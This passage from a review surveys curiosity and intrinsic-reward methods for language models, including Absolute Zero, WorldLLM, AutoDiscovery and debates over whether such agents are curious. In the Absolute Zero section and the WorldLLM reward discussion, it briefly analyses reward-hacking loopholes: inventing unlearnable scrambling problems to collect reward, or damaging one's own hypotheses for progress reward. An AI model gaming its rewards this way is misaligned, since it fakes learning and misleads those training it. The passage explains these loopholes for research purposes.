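All these methods need a supply of problems. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a single model both invents the problems and solves them. Each problem concerns a short program, its input and its output, and hides one of the three. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to

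- work out the output for the input 3 (deduction),
- find an input that produces 7 (abduction), or
- write the program, given that 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 5 (induction).

The computer runs the program to find or check the answer, so nobody has to supply solutions. The process began with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

The model earns 1 for solving a problem. For inventing one, it earns

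reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 − the solver's success rate

| Successes in 8 attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the problem | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The formula gives the largest reward to the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for problems of moderate difficulty. Novelty comes from the prompt, which includes some of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one, and the formula does not measure it.

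A 7-billion-weight model specialised in programming improved from an average of 40.2% to 50.4% on tests of mathematics and programming. That was 1.8 points better than the best comparable model, although its competitors had trained on thousands of human-collected problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though it had trained only on programs. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a model from another family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-collected problems. The method's advantage therefore depends on the starting model.

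The formula estimates learning from the solver's current success rate and does not check whether the solver improves, which leaves a possible loophole. Suppose the model writes a program that thoroughly scrambles its input and returns a single 0 or 1. The system rejects programs whose output varies between runs, but this one passes because it always gives the same output for the same input. A solver that cannot follow the scrambling will guess right about half the time, so the reward stays at about 0.5 even though the solver learns nothing. PowerPlay, by contrast, accepts a problem only together with a change that lets the solver solve it.

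Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying things while reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". They recommended more research on the safety of systems that choose their own training.

### Predictions about the world

In Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, a language model tries to predict what will happen in a text-based game. The player can pick things up and combine them. Water makes a seed grow, a grown plant feeds a small animal, and a large animal needs two plants. The system has three parts:

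- One language model predicts the result of each action, with a list of hypotheses about the game in its prompt.
- Another proposes new hypotheses in plain English. The system usually keeps a new list if it makes the recent events more probable.
- A small separate network plays the game and earns intrinsic reward for finding events that might improve the hypotheses.

The language models' weights never change. Everything the system learns about the game goes into the hypotheses or into the network that plays. Levy and colleagues compared three rewards. One was surprise, the prediction error under the current hypotheses. Another was learning progress on each event:

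progress reward = |log probability under the old hypotheses − log probability under the new ones|

The third averaged this progress over types of event that the researchers had defined by hand, such as moving or growing a plant. The table shows how well the system predicted two types of event over the whole run. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than having no hypotheses, and a negative score is worse.

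| How the player chose actions | Growing a plant | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise reward | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Progress reward, averaged by type | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Progress reward for each event | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Following the mix of events in the test | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Rewarding surprise worked best, contrary to the usual argument for learning progress. Much of this result is due to the game. Complicated events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so surprise led the player toward the events that mattered most. The game also had no source of random noise (a "noisy television") to distract the player. The player rewarded for progress on each event mostly walked around. When the reward was progress averaged by type, results varied so much between runs that its advantage over random play is uncertain. Levy and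 colleagues do not expect surprise to work as well in more complex environments.

The progress reward also uses an absolute value, so the player earns as much when new hypotheses make a prediction worse as when they make it better. The researchers chose this to detect forgetting, but if a system could edit its own hypotheses, it would also earn reward for damaging them.

With the surprise reward, the model's top three predictions included the correct result of growing a plant 74% of the time, compared with never when it had no hypotheses. But when Levy and colleagues reworded the game's descriptions, the system failed on every complicated event. Many of its hypotheses contained quoted examples instead of general rules.

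*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to real data. A language model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset and estimates how likely it is to be true. The system tests the hypothesis on the data, and the model makes a new estimate. The reward is the size of the change in belief, a form of information gain that the researchers call Bayesian surprise.

Across 21 datasets in fields such as biology and economics, the system found 5–29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than rival methods did with the same budget. This is weak evidence of the system's value, since it was searching for such discoveries. Two-thirds of its discoveries also surprised experts in the field, which is stronger evidence. But a surprising result is not necessarily true or important, and searching many hypotheses for the most unexpected results also tends to turn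 up patterns that arose by chance.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses information gain to penalise an agent for observations that add nothing to what it knows about its situation.

### Is it curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop calling most of these methods curious. Once training ends, a language model is a fixed function that turns text into probabilities for the next token. Making it write more varied answers changes how a program samples from that function, but does not improve anyone's knowledge of the world. They argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically", by chance, rather than out of curiosity.

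They propose five requirements for a curious agent and offer behavioural tests for four of them:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds | The agent predicts the result of an action beforehand, and testers compare the prediction with what happens |
| Update from interaction | After a set of observations, the agent's errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent without the observations |
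| Act to learn | Among actions about equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when testers remove the curiosity signal |
| Retain the improvement | The agent's predictions stay accurate when testers clear its context but not its stored memory, and get worse when they clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | None |

The last requirement applies only to open-ended curiosity. An agent that investigates a subject chosen by people can still be curious if it meets the other four.

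Curiosity-Driven Exploration fails this standard because it never predicts how an environment will respond. WorldLLM meets the first four requirements without changing the language model's weights. AutoDiscovery comes closer than WorldLLM to choosing what to investigate, but people still supply its datasets.

The same reasoning excludes RepExp and G2RL, which compare a model's answers only with each other. Absolute Zero is harder to classify. The model chooses its own problems, and the deduction problems require it to predict what a computer will do. But it learns over a long training run, whereas Amayuelas and colleagues want an agent to improve during the investigation and to use what it has learned when choosing its next step.

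Critics are right that the perplexity bonus does not measure whether a model has learned anything about the world. This is a criticism of the name more than of the method, since Dai and colleagues aimed to improve mathematics scores and did so. The limitation matters more for an agent doing research, because a hundred varied proposals are of little use if the agent cannot identify which experiment would be most informative.

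### Learning from the context

The most serious counter-argument is that a language model does learn while it works. Its predictions improve as its context fills with observations, though its weights stay the same. Some researchers interpret this in-context learning as a form of belief updating, in which the model infers from the examples what kind of situation it is in.

Amayuelas and colleagues grant that in-context learning can meet the requirements to predict the environment and to update from interaction. But it does not make an agent choose actions in order to learn, and the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. They add that better prompting or sampling cannot fix either problem.

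That last claim seems too strong. Someone could instruct an agent to run the most informative experiment and save its conclusions in a file. If the agent did both well, and stopped preferring informative experiments when the instruction was removed, it would apparently pass their tests. They also say that when a system's workings are hidden, we should conclude only that nobody has yet demonstrated curiosity in it. The computation inside a large language model is hidden in this way, so the evidence supports that conclusion better than the claim that current agents are not curious.

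Amayuelas and colleagues report that, in a 2026 study, Elmoznino and colleagues, whose theorem relates surprise to information gain, trained a policy to maximise the learning progress of a model that learned only from its context. The method worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment. Fixed weights therefore do not rule out choosing actions in order to learn, but the limitation is severe for practical agents, since a coding agent changes its environment whenever it edits a file.

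In the other study, Engländer and colleagues found that language-model agents come across useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it. This suggests that an agent with tools does not necessarily learn from what it finds. It also suggests a limit on novelty rewards, because rewarding an agent for discovering information does not make the agent use it.

### Can a system be curious about itself?

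*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, requires an agent to predict the environment, not its own output. This appears to contradict his 2010 theory, which allowed a system to earn curiosity reward by finding patterns in its own calculations.

The two positions have the same implication for the perplexity bonus. Under the 2010 theory, a model is rewarded for improving, wherever the data come from, and it does not improve at anything by writing an improbable sentence.

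A system that gets better at predicting its own computations would count as curious under the 2010 theory, but the wording of the 2026 requirement excludes it. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to treat some of a system's own computations as part of its environment, as the 1997 betting system did with its memory. An agent that runs a program and predicts the result does not control that result, even if the program never interacts with the outside world. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the betting system as a form of curiosity and PowerPlay as an extension of it, so they presumably do not mean to exclude such cases.

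Exploratory Sampling uses a distiller that predicts the model's activations and learns from each token, and it steers the model toward what the distiller predicts badly. This closely resembles Schmidhuber's curiosity reward of 1990, except that the data come entirely from the model's own writing. The method fails the 2026 requirements because it involves no interaction with an environment. It also falls short of the 2010 theory because it favours large errors whether or not the distiller can learn to reduce them. The two standards would still disagree about a version that rewarded the distiller's improvement, which would satisfy the 2010 theory but fail the 2026 requirements unless the model's activations counted as an environment.

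### Rewarding the upkeep of knowledge

In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite criticism to that of Amayuelas and colleagues. They consider existing intrinsic rewards too closely tied to the environment, so an agent may learn one environment thoroughly but be badly prepared for the next. They propose rewarding an agent for keeping its knowledge in a form it can easily adapt.

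Their measure, representational empowerment, applies empowerment to a library of knowledge, Z, instead of to the outside world:

representational empowerment = the largest possible value of [H(Z′) − H(Z′, given the edits)]

Z′ is the library after a short series of edits, and H is again uncertainty in bits. For example, a library scores 3 bits if eight different edits would lead with certainty to eight different libraries.

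In the main example, an agent learns to play melodies and keeps a library of small musical programs. It might replace its programs for moving up and down in pitch with one more general program that takes the direction as an input. It might also combine a program for repetition with one for broken chords. The measure discourages replacing the whole library with one enormous program that can produce any melody, because a small edit to such a program would have unpredictable effects.

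This reward comes closer than the others in this section to a drive for self-modification. The agent would earn reward for being easy to rewrite, whereas agents that rewrite their code do so to score better on tests. The reward has the same weakness as ordinary empowerment, since a library of meaningless programs could be just as varied and controllable as a useful one. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by considering a new program for the library only after it has helped with a task, so the agent's curiosity about its own knowledge depends on outside tasks.
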